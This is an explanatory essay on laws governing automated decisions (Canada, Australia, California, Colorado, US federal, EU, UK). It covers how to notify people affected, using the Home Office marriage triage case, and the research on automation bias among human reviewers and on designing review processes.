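Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, including the immigration department. It covers systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign at the end. The department must assess each system's impact on a four-level scale, tell clients about the automation beforehand and explain the decision afterwards. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

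The directive is government policy and does not cover private companies. It requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it does not create a new right of appeal, so someone refused a visa still has to challenge the refusal through the existing routes.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. This definition can cover many scoring tools. The organisation does not have to contact the people affected or offer a review, so a rejected applicant would have to find the policy and guess whether it described their case. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million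 or less are exempt from the Act.

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on notice, opt-outs and access. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. They don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more exact than "meaningful", but it leaves a similar gap because the regulations don't require notice when a reviewer meets it.

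A Californian business must usually let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. It does not have to offer either option for a hiring decision if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Rejected applicants can still ask how the business used the tool on them.

Another Californian law, in force since January 2025, is stricter with health insurers. Under it, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary, and the insurer cannot leave that decision to AI.

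Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those on employment, housing or credit. Organisations must give notice when they use it and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. People can ask the organisation to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. These dates may change again, so organisations may want to check the current text before relying on them.

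US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The previous administration's memorandum had also required agencies to notify people whom AI had harmed, but M-25-21 dropped that duty. An agency can therefore offer an appeal without telling the person that AI contributed to the decision.

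### When the organisation believes its staff decide

The main weakness of the EU and UK rules is that the organisation itself first decides whether they apply. If it wrongly concludes that its staff make the decisions, as many employers in the ICO's recruitment study probably did, it doesn't tell people about the automation or offer them human intervention. The mistake can last for years without anyone complaining.

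A second problem is that automation bias can make a decision with meaningful human involvement just as wrong as one that nobody considered, even if the organisation classifies everything correctly. For example, a benefits officer might read a file carefully but trust a wrong fraud score over the claimant's evidence. The claimant would have no right to human intervention under UK data protection law, because the officer was meaningfully involved. The EU position is less clear, because a court might find under SCHUFA that the officer drew strongly on the score.

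In both the EU and the UK, people can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not a decision was automated, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. A rejected job applicant who asks for everything the employer holds about them may discover a score that the rejection email did not mention. People can also demand that the organisation correct inaccurate data, such as a record of a flight they never took. But applicants have to be suspicious enough to ask, and correcting the data does not necessarily change the decision.

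Laws triggered by a decision's outcome apply whether or not the decision counts as automated. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles people who are refused a loan to specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person decided, a program decided, or an employee signed off on a program's decision.

An organisation can do the same voluntarily by offering reasons and a human review after every serious adverse decision. This takes staff time, particularly if many people ask, but the organisation no longer has to judge correctly how much its staff contributed. In the EU, however, Article 22 still prohibits a solely automated decision that fits none of the three exceptions, even if the organisation offers reasons and a review.

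### Permission with safeguards, or prohibition with exceptions

The best argument for the UK approach is that it gives employers less reason to hide automation. An employer that admits to automating rejections in the EU may have to stop, because it will often struggle to show that automation was necessary or that applicants freely consented. It therefore has a reason to have a manager nominally approve the rejections and to call the software decision support. In the UK the same employer can usually continue if it provides the four safeguards. An applicant may be better off with a real review of an openly automated decision than with a token reviewer and no rights.

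The UK rule also allows useful automation that the exceptions might exclude. Software can decide simple cases quickly and consistently. A person who gets a wrong answer in a minute and can have it properly reviewed may be better off than one who waits weeks for an overworked official.

EDRi's objection to the Commission's proposal applies more strongly to the UK, which has gone further. A prohibition limits what an organisation may do to anyone, including people who never learn about the decision. In SCHUFA the court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition of this kind and applies without anyone having to invoke it. The UK's right to human intervention helps only people who find out and then act. In the earlier hypothetical example, only 100 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused did both.

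That is a serious objection, but the prohibition protected people less in practice than on paper. The UK still had the old prohibition, with its three exceptions, when the ICO spoke to employers for its study, yet some were automating rejections without realising it. Unless a regulator checks, a ban has little effect on an organisation that doesn't know it is automating decisions.

How the law defines meaningful human involvement, and how actively regulators test it, therefore probably matter more to people affected by hidden automation than whether the law permits or prohibits automated decisions. The case for the UK's choice depends on the prediction that organisations will be more open about automation when openness has fewer drawbacks for them. The ICO could test this by returning to the employers it spoke to and counting how many now tell rejected applicants that software made the decision.

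## Telling the people affected

Notice is the most direct way for an organisation to raise k, the share of wrongly treated people who learn of an error. A good notice also makes the next step obvious, which can raise a, the share of them who appeal. Many decision letters do neither because they give the outcome but not how the organisation reached it.

### What a usable notice contains

A usable notice covers the outcome, the part AI played, the data and factors that mattered in the person's case, how to respond and by when, and whether the organisation will wait to act on the decision until it has considered the response. The law often requires less, but an organisation is usually free to do more.

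In an invented example, a council refuses to renew a tenant's rent grant. A typical letter might read:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we are unable to renew your grant because you do not meet our eligibility criteria. We may use technology to help us process applications. Please see our privacy policy for details.

The tenant cannot tell which criterion she failed, so she has no way of knowing whether the council made a mistake. A usable notice is longer, but it still fits on one page:

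> We have refused to renew your rent grant of £150 a month because our records show that your pay is over the limit. Software worked out your average pay and recommended refusal. An officer approved the recommendation but did not check your payslips. The software used your employer's pay reports: £1,650 in July, £2,550 in August and £1,650 in September, an average of £1,950. The limit is £1,800 a month, not counting one-off payments. If a figure is wrong, or if there is something else we should know, you can call, write or visit us by 30 November. A payslip is enough to start with. A different officer, who can change the decision, will reply within 14 days. We will keep paying your grant until then. If we still refuse, you will not have to pay that money back.

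The tenant remembers that her August pay included £900 of back pay. Without it she averages £1,650, which is under the limit, and one payslip proves it. She can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the software.

The sentence about the officer is probably the hardest for the council to write. "A member of staff reviewed your application" would be true, but the tenant would assume that somebody had looked at her payslips. To be more exact, the council has to find out what its officer did, and it may find that what it called decision support was an automated decision.

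The council's letter also lets the tenant reply before the money stops, a chance HMRC's child benefit claimants never had. Organisations can tell people about software before using it, so that people can send accurate information. But people can't find an error in a decision that hasn't been made, so the organisation still has to write again when it decides.

A line in a privacy policy would not tell the tenant whether software had affected her application or which pay figures it had used, because it describes only what the organisation may do with anyone's data. Public registers would not tell her either, because they describe tools rather than individual cases. This is true even of the UK government's register of algorithmic tools, which is "internationally renowned as best practice", according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory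 across government* (2025).

### How the Home Office picks marriages to investigate

When a couple plans to marry in the UK and one of them is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status, the registrar refers them to the Home Office. Officials there look for sham marriages, in which the relationship isn't genuine and at least one partner wants to get round immigration controls. The Home Office has used an automated system for this since 2015, and in April 2019 it introduced a version developed through machine learning on past referrals, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021).

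The software assesses couples in England and Wales against a set of risk factors, using what they told the registrar and any suspicions the registrar reported, and gives each couple a pass or a fail. Couples who pass can normally marry after the usual 28-day notice period, but if a couple fails, the Home Office can extend the period to 70 days and investigate.

An investigation is intrusive. Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, which the charity gave to Parliament in 2021, explains that officials ask couples for more information and often ask to interview them and visit their homes. Couples who refuse cannot marry. If officials conclude that the marriage is a sham, the couple can still marry, but one or both partners may face removal from the country.

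The Home Office has to write to each couple within 28 days of their giving notice. According to its staff guidance, *Marriage investigations (accessible)* (2025), officials use the letter to tell the couple whether they will investigate, ask them to cooperate and confirm their contact details, and warn that they will probably not get permission to marry if they fail to comply without a reasonable excuse. The guidance's description of the letter includes nothing about software. In an article published by the Legal Action Group, the Public Law Project uses these letters as an example of how people learn only the result, without knowing that automation played a role.

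The couple therefore knows what to do next but not what raised the suspicion. One risk factor is how often the two have flown together, since many shared flights suggest a stronger relationship. A couple that always travels by train could easily explain their lack of shared flights if they knew it mattered. They can still show at the interview that their relationship is genuine, but by then they are under investigation.

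### Three years of asking

The Public Law Project asked the Home Office about the tool on 27 November 2020. Within three weeks the Home Office confirmed that it used a triage model. It also released an equality impact assessment, an internal document on how the model might affect different groups, but blacked out the list of eight criteria. The charity asked for an internal review in January 2021, and in June the Home Office again refused to disclose the list.

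The charity then complained to the Information Commissioner, who sided with the Home Office in July 2022. It appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and lost in February 2023. The Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) records that by then three criteria were public: unusual behaviour noticed by the registrar, the number of shared journeys and the age difference. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the charity's final appeal on 28 February 2024, more than three years after the first request, and the other five criteria stayed secret.

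By then the list was out of date. In early 2023 the Home Office had told the charity, which was threatening a separate legal challenge, that the tool now used six criteria. The Home Office did not explain when or why it had changed them.

The role of staff had changed too. The impact assessment suggested that nobody checked some of the failed cases before an investigation began. The Home Office later told the charity that a manual review had been mandatory for every failed case since at least the end of 2021. Its current guidance says an extension follows "additional scrutiny from a decision maker". The December 2021 version, which the Upper Tribunal quoted, did not include those words. Software alone may therefore have selected some couples for investigation between 2019 and 2021. The letter, as the guidance describes it, would not have let couples work out whether this had happened to them.

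The document that the charity obtained also showed differences in failure rates by nationality, which no couple could have seen from their own case. Between 20% and 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed the triage, against about 15% for Pakistani and 10% for Indian partners, according to evidence in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The Home Office says that nationality is not one of the criteria. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the tribunal that the gap could come from biased observations by registrars, from biased past investigations that the model had learned from, or from real differences in how common sham marriages are. The failure rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not show how many of the flagged couples were genuine.

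The First-tier Tribunal accepted that there would be some indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral process puts one group at a disadvantage. It still refused to order disclosure, partly because people had other ways to get information, such as their data protection rights over automated decisions. The charity objected that exemptions for immigration and crime effectively remove those rights. The Upper Tribunal agreed that the First-tier Tribunal should have dealt with the exemptions, but did not think this changed the result.

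### A tool that recommends enforcement cases

The Home Office later cited the Commissioner's decision on the marriage criteria to defend secrecy about another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the campaign group made freedom of information requests for a year before it received anything about IPIC.

The fullest official description of IPIC is in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024) on a request for documents about it. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which case staff should take up next and what action to consider. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no target for either, and must enter any accepted action in a separate system before it takes effect. The Home Office says that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant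 an application or bail and does not use machine learning or profiling. The Commissioner read the withheld material and accepted this account.

If the account is right, IPIC is decision support. But the Commissioner relied partly on user guides, and logs of caseworkers' decisions would be better evidence. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which is used to review electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

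It is less obvious when to notify someone whose case has only moved up a list. A letter sent then could warn someone evading lawful enforcement, and there may never be any action to contest. The Home Office could wait until it acts, then explain in its letter about the action that software had moved the case up the list.

### Qualifying next time or proving the decision wrong

Most technical work on explaining AI decisions to the people affected has focused on what researchers call recourse, which means telling people who accept a refusal what to change before they apply again. People who think a refusal is wrong want evidence against it, an aim researchers call contestability.

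The standard tool is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as "had your income been higher, you would have been approved". It is easy to produce and understand, and useful for planning, but it assumes that the organisation's data and model are right. The tenant might hear that she would have qualified if her average pay had been £150 lower, and conclude that she earns too much.

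Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a woman refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her the ratio she needed, she may realise that hers is already low enough. But many different changes would have got her the mortgage, and the bank might tell her about one involving her savings instead. It would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Huang and Grote say that this guarantees that any error will come to light, which is too optimistic, since people overlook mistakes and may not have the papers to check. Even so, showing her the record is much more likely to reveal the error than relying on the bank to mention the right change.

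The organisation can also avoid trouble by choosing which counterfactual to give. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Telling such an applicant "You would have got the job with a PhD" might be truthful but would be useless to him, whereas "you would have got the job with a better personality score" could lead to a lawsuit. Checking thoroughly for discrimination is laborious, because a model might treat white men differently without treating all men or all white people differently. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to test, and four give 15.

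One proposed remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Because case workers cost money, this is more realistic for mortgage decisions than for parking permits.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows why a counterfactual cannot prove a refusal wrong. Suppose a lender's model rejects one applicant but would approve someone almost identical. If the two deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Near-identical people also sometimes deserve different decisions, as when one loan applicant is 17 and the other 18.

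The two papers differ partly because Huang and Grote ask what information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what is enough to overturn the decision. The standard for triggering a review is lower and suits a notice better, because the tenant should not have to prove her case before anyone looks at it.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. A notice can reveal two of them by listing the data and inviting people to add to it. One is wrong data, such as HMRC's record of a departure that never happened. The other is relevant evidence that the software did not consider, such as Sharna Vincent's 30 years with the same employer.

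The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that trains a model makes some arbitrary choices along the way, and different choices would have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some applicants differently. If the lender builds many such models, then for any one applicant:

**share of models that are wrong ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)**

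For example, if seven of ten models refuse an applicant and three approve her, at least three are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. A model is "wrong" here if its answer differs from the one her data warrant at the lender's chosen level of risk, assuming the data are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement to applicants. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal automatically, because the seven could be right. This method also requires the lender to build and check several models, and it doesn't help where the software applies a fixed rule, as in the tenant's case.

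A notice can help people both challenge a decision and qualify next time if it keeps the two separate. The data and the right to respond should come first, because advice on how to qualify next time implies that this decision was correct.

### Objections to telling people

The Home Office's main argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria will change their behaviour or their story to avoid detection. It told the Commissioner that organised criminals could sell advice on passing the triage. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor and witness for the Public Law Project, replied that some characteristics cannot be changed, that others are hard to fake, and that knowing a criterion has limited use without knowing how the model weighs it.

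The Upper Tribunal found this less relevant to sham marriages, where people may lie, or criminals may pick couples who fit. Nobody had produced evidence that couples changed their behaviour after three criteria became public. The tribunal only had to decide whether the earlier ruling was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, so its judgment is weak evidence that disclosure would do harm.

The tribunals were considering whether to release the criteria publicly, and a notice can reveal much less. The Home Office already says in its public guidance that it triages couples against risk factors, and does so manually for Scotland and Northern Ireland, so telling an English couple that software selected them would give a criminal almost nothing new. Public Law Project's *Governance of AI* says that Canada and France require public bodies to notify individuals when they use automation to reach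 a decision.

Details about the couple's own case are riskier to disclose, because a criminal network could collect letters and work out the criteria. The Home Office could reasonably name its sources, such as travel records and the registrar's report, but withhold the thresholds and weights. The couple would then have less information for challenging the decision, so whoever reviews the case should see what the letter left out.

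A related worry is that notice will tip off a fraud suspect, who may then destroy evidence. This can justify delaying notice until an investigator has secured the evidence. But a claimant whose payments have stopped already knows that something is wrong, so the worry does not justify omitting the software's role from a letter that the organisation is sending anyway.

Some people may also be alarmed to learn that AI was involved, even if the decision was right. Specific wording should help, since "software worked out your average pay" is less worrying than "we use AI to make decisions". Organisations can also give the full notice only for adverse decisions, where people have most to gain from it. Binns told the First-tier Tribunal that transparency is important for public trust, but this was his expert opinion. Trust could fall if people learn that nobody read their file, which would be a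 reason for staff to start reading files.

Few people read privacy policies, but they are more likely to read about the use of software if the information is in a letter about losing money, not in a separate leaflet. But some letters go to old addresses, and some people are too ill or frightened to open them. An organisation that treats silence as agreement, as HMRC did, will penalise people who never saw the notice.

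### Testing a notice

Neither of the 2026 papers on contestability tested its proposals on people. An organisation can test whether a new notice works by sending it to a random half of the people it refuses and the old letter to the rest. Both versions have to meet the legal minimum. The table shows invented results for such a test.

| | Old letter | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
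| Appeals | 50 | 150 |
| Appeals upheld | 40 | 90 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 60% |

With the new notice, reviewers correct 50 more wrong refusals, but they also have to spend time on 60 weak appeals instead of 10. Managers who looked only at the overturn rate might conclude that the notice encourages weak appeals and miss the additional corrections. If the number of upheld appeals had stayed at 40, the notice would have failed at its main purpose, even if people said they preferred it.

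## What reviewers should know and see, and how well they catch errors

A clear notice can prompt someone to appeal a wrong decision, but the person reviewing the appeal still has to recognise the mistake, as does an officer who checks a recommendation before the decision takes effect. Experiments suggest that reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes but miss many, and that telling them the advice came from AI makes little difference by itself. They seem to do better when they can see evidence the software ignored or got wrong.

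### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. It leads to two kinds of error. A benefits officer might approve a wrong refusal because the software recommended it, or overlook an urgent case because the software did not flag it.

The effect can be large even among specialists. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

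General training in AI does not seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious planted errors. Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that the group given them averaged 73.3% accuracy, against 84.9% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the planted errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

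Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 occupations, with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured particular races. With no AI or a neutral one, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was visibly wrong, so even a careful reviewer who looks at one file at a time has little chance of noticing this kind of bias.

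The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with people who make such decisions at work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version left them out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants, and earned more if the people they chose did well. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one.

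The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who worked alone favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias but were still biased by nationality.

Participants often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation. However, they still followed the AI often enough for its discrimination to affect their choices.

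### An accidental test on a child welfare hotline

All of these participants knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the evidence on oversight comes from artificial tasks like these, which leaves a gap between research and practice. A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study reviewers in their ordinary work.

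Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores most reports from 1 to 20, based on records such as past contact with child welfare services. If the software predicts a very high risk that the child will be taken into care, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later found that a fault had corrupted some of the data used to calculate the scores, for example by returning zeros where the records showed past events.

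*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to hotline staff with recalculated scores for 11,802 reports. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline staff had noticed real risks and had not merely guessed the correct score.

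Staff were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the software flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference is modest, but some of the wrongly flagged reports may still have deserved an investigation.

### Whether it helps to know that the advice came from AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of this in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though human experts had prepared all of it.

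The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy among the radiologists or the other physicians, but wrong advice lowered it substantially. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the advice both times.

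A reviewer's stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that they check its output. Reviewers' attitudes to advice labelled as AI also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it higher when they thought it came from AI.

Gaube and colleagues could not test whether knowing the source helps people spot mistakes typical of AI, because humans wrote the errors in their study. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot drafted a summary can check it for invented facts, such as job duties that an applicant never had. The reviewer might not expect such errors from a colleague who had read the file.

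Even a specific warning may not stop people from following biased AI advice. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew the advice came from AI. The researchers also told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it preferred. It still shifted their choices. Some may have followed it knowingly, since they were earning money from their choices and the generic version predicted performance better. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

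*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. But sceptical people may simply be more careful, so this does not prove that an organisation can improve checking by making its staff more sceptical.

The evidence therefore does not support relying on disclosure to staff to catch errors. Disclosure is still useful because staff who know about the software can check the data behind an output, report a fault to the right people and tell the person affected truthfully how the decision was made.

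### Twelve assumptions that can fail

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic. The table summarises them.

| Subject | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | The system will work under the conditions its designers expected | Real cases turn out to be messier |
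| The technology | It will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise that a case is unusual |
| People and systems together | Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation narrows the options a reviewer considers |
| People and systems together | A decision is not automated if a person supervises | The person may accept the output because software produced it |
| People and systems together | Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of an override |
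| People and systems together | A person and a machine do better than either alone | They can combine each other's weaknesses |
| People and systems together | Reviewers have the means to override | The screen may hide the problem or make it hard to act |
| People and systems together | Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| People and systems together | Oversight makes up for a poor system | Reviewers miss subtle errors, and the organisation tests the system less |
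| How people behave | Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to step in |
| How people behave | They are able to do it | Attention fades when errors are rare |
| How people behave | They have the right intentions | Targets may reward speed over accuracy |

Ten of the EDPS's twelve main examples are case histories, such as plane crashes and failed government systems, and two are experiments. So the list is more useful for finding weak points in a review process than for estimating how often each assumption fails.

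The assumption about attention may matter more as software improves. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so readers had plenty of chances to learn to distrust them. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases gets little practice at spotting errors and can easily stop looking for them.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and similar texts. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

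The second part of the argument is that if the safeguard does not work, a government can still use it to defend a poor system. It can answer critics by pointing to the person who checks the output, and blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leadership had chosen to use it.

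Green also argues that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

A reviewer can catch many errors and still increase the total number. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications for rent money, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. A reviewer reverses 40 of the wrong refusals, but also 45 (5%) of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 60 people wrongly refused and 45 wrongly approved, or 105 errors instead of 100. The review may still be worthwhile, because wrongly refusing someone rent money may do more harm than wrongly paying it. If a wrong refusal is counted as twice as harmful as a wrong payment, the total harm falls from 200 to 165.

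Green proposes that, before using a system, a public body should have to justify it in writing, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. This is sensible for new systems, but it would not help people when an organisation is already automating decisions about them without realising it.

The hotline study is the best counterexample to Green's argument, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. It shows that reviewers can catch errors in real work with serious consequences, even when the software gives no sign of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff could do this. Staff heard the details of each call and had time to look up the original records, which still showed the history that the software had missed. They had learned to assess reports before the software existed. The screen showed only a score, with no explanation that might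 have persuaded them to skip the records.

The study could not separate these conditions because it used past staff decisions. Experience may be the hardest to preserve, because an officer who joined after the software arrived has never had to assess a case without it. An organisation may therefore need to give new staff practice on cases with no score.

The type of error probably mattered too. Staff could catch many of the wrong scores because the county's records directly contradicted them. Reviewers of a job applicant's personality test result rarely have comparable records to check it against, and sometimes nobody can say what the right result was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes automation bias hard to prove, and that expert testimony seems to be the only practical way to do so for now.

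### When to show the score

An organisation can show reviewers the score from the start, withhold it until they have recorded a judgement, or give them only the evidence.

| What the reviewer sees | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The score at once | It is quick, and an accurate score helps | The score steers what the reviewer looks for |
| The evidence, then the score after a first judgement | The reviewer has to form a view, and the organisation can see how often the score changes it | It takes longer, and reviewers may rush the first judgement |
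| The evidence without a recommendation | There is no answer to copy | Software may still choose which evidence stands out, and the reviewer loses the help of a good score |

Showing the score at once is the most common design in the experiments above, and its risk depends on the system's accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

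*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's output reduces this over-reliance. Green also calls the approach promising. The EDPS says it can also reveal automation bias. If an officer first writes "approve", then sees a low score and changes to "refuse" without new evidence, the organisation has a record of the score's influence. The EDPS recommends the approach for tasks that are not urgent. A hotline worker handling a call about a child in immediate danger should see everything at once.

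Reviewers have to make their judgement before they see anything that reveals the score, such as a red label or a file's position in a queue. In an appeal, the reviewer already knows the answer was no, but the organisation can still withhold the score and the first officer's notes until the reviewer has read the person's evidence.

Showing reviewers evidence without a recommendation suits cases where they can judge well from the documents. For the tenant whose back pay pushed her over the limit for a rent grant, the software could show three months' pay and highlight that August's was £900 higher than the other months', and the officer would then ask why. This would still influence the officer, because people give more weight to whatever software highlights.

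*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of a score reduce over-reliance if checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. An officer can check "pay in August: £2,550" against a payslip in seconds, but can't check "low resilience" that way. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

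For refusals and appeals, it is probably best for reviewers to judge from the evidence first and then see the score with the data behind it. Most of the support for this comes from experiments, so an organisation should measure whether it works for its own staff. Airport screening machines sometimes project a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag and afterwards show the screener whether they caught it. An organisation could do the same with invented case files that contain a known error, as long as no real person's decision depends on them. It should also include invented files with correct refusals, or it will not notice reviewers who catch errors by overriding everything.

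### Hiding a score is different from hiding the system

Withholding a score from a reviewer differs from the secrecy that causes many problems elsewhere, because the reviewer knows that the system exists, what data it uses and when its output will appear. They can allow for its influence on how the case reached them and ask to see the output later if something seems odd.

Staff who do not know about the system cannot do any of this. A visa officer who does not know that software selected a pile of files as high-risk may conclude that applicants in general have become less honest.

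Reviewers who don't know AI is involved can also mistake one source for two. Suppose an officer's first check misses 20% of wrong refusals. A second, independent check that also misses 20% would reduce the misses to 4%. But if the second source is a "colleague's note" that the same software wrote from the same wrong data, checking it will catch none of the errors the first check missed, and 20% will still get through. The officer will feel more confident anyway, because two sources seem to agree.

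An organisation may reasonably decide never to show an appeal reviewer the score, as long as the reviewer still sees the data used to produce it, because a wrong pay figure or travel record may be the whole reason for the appeal.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many systems let staff approve a recommendation with one click but ask for a written reason if they override it. The organisation may only want to learn from overrides, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, recommends giving users a way to justify them. But if staff have to explain only their overrides, agreeing is easier.

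A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that the reviewer would spend B minutes to avoid one wrong decision, considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad, and needs C extra minutes to override. If p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the software is wrong, overriding is worth the effort only if:

**p > ½ + C / 2B**

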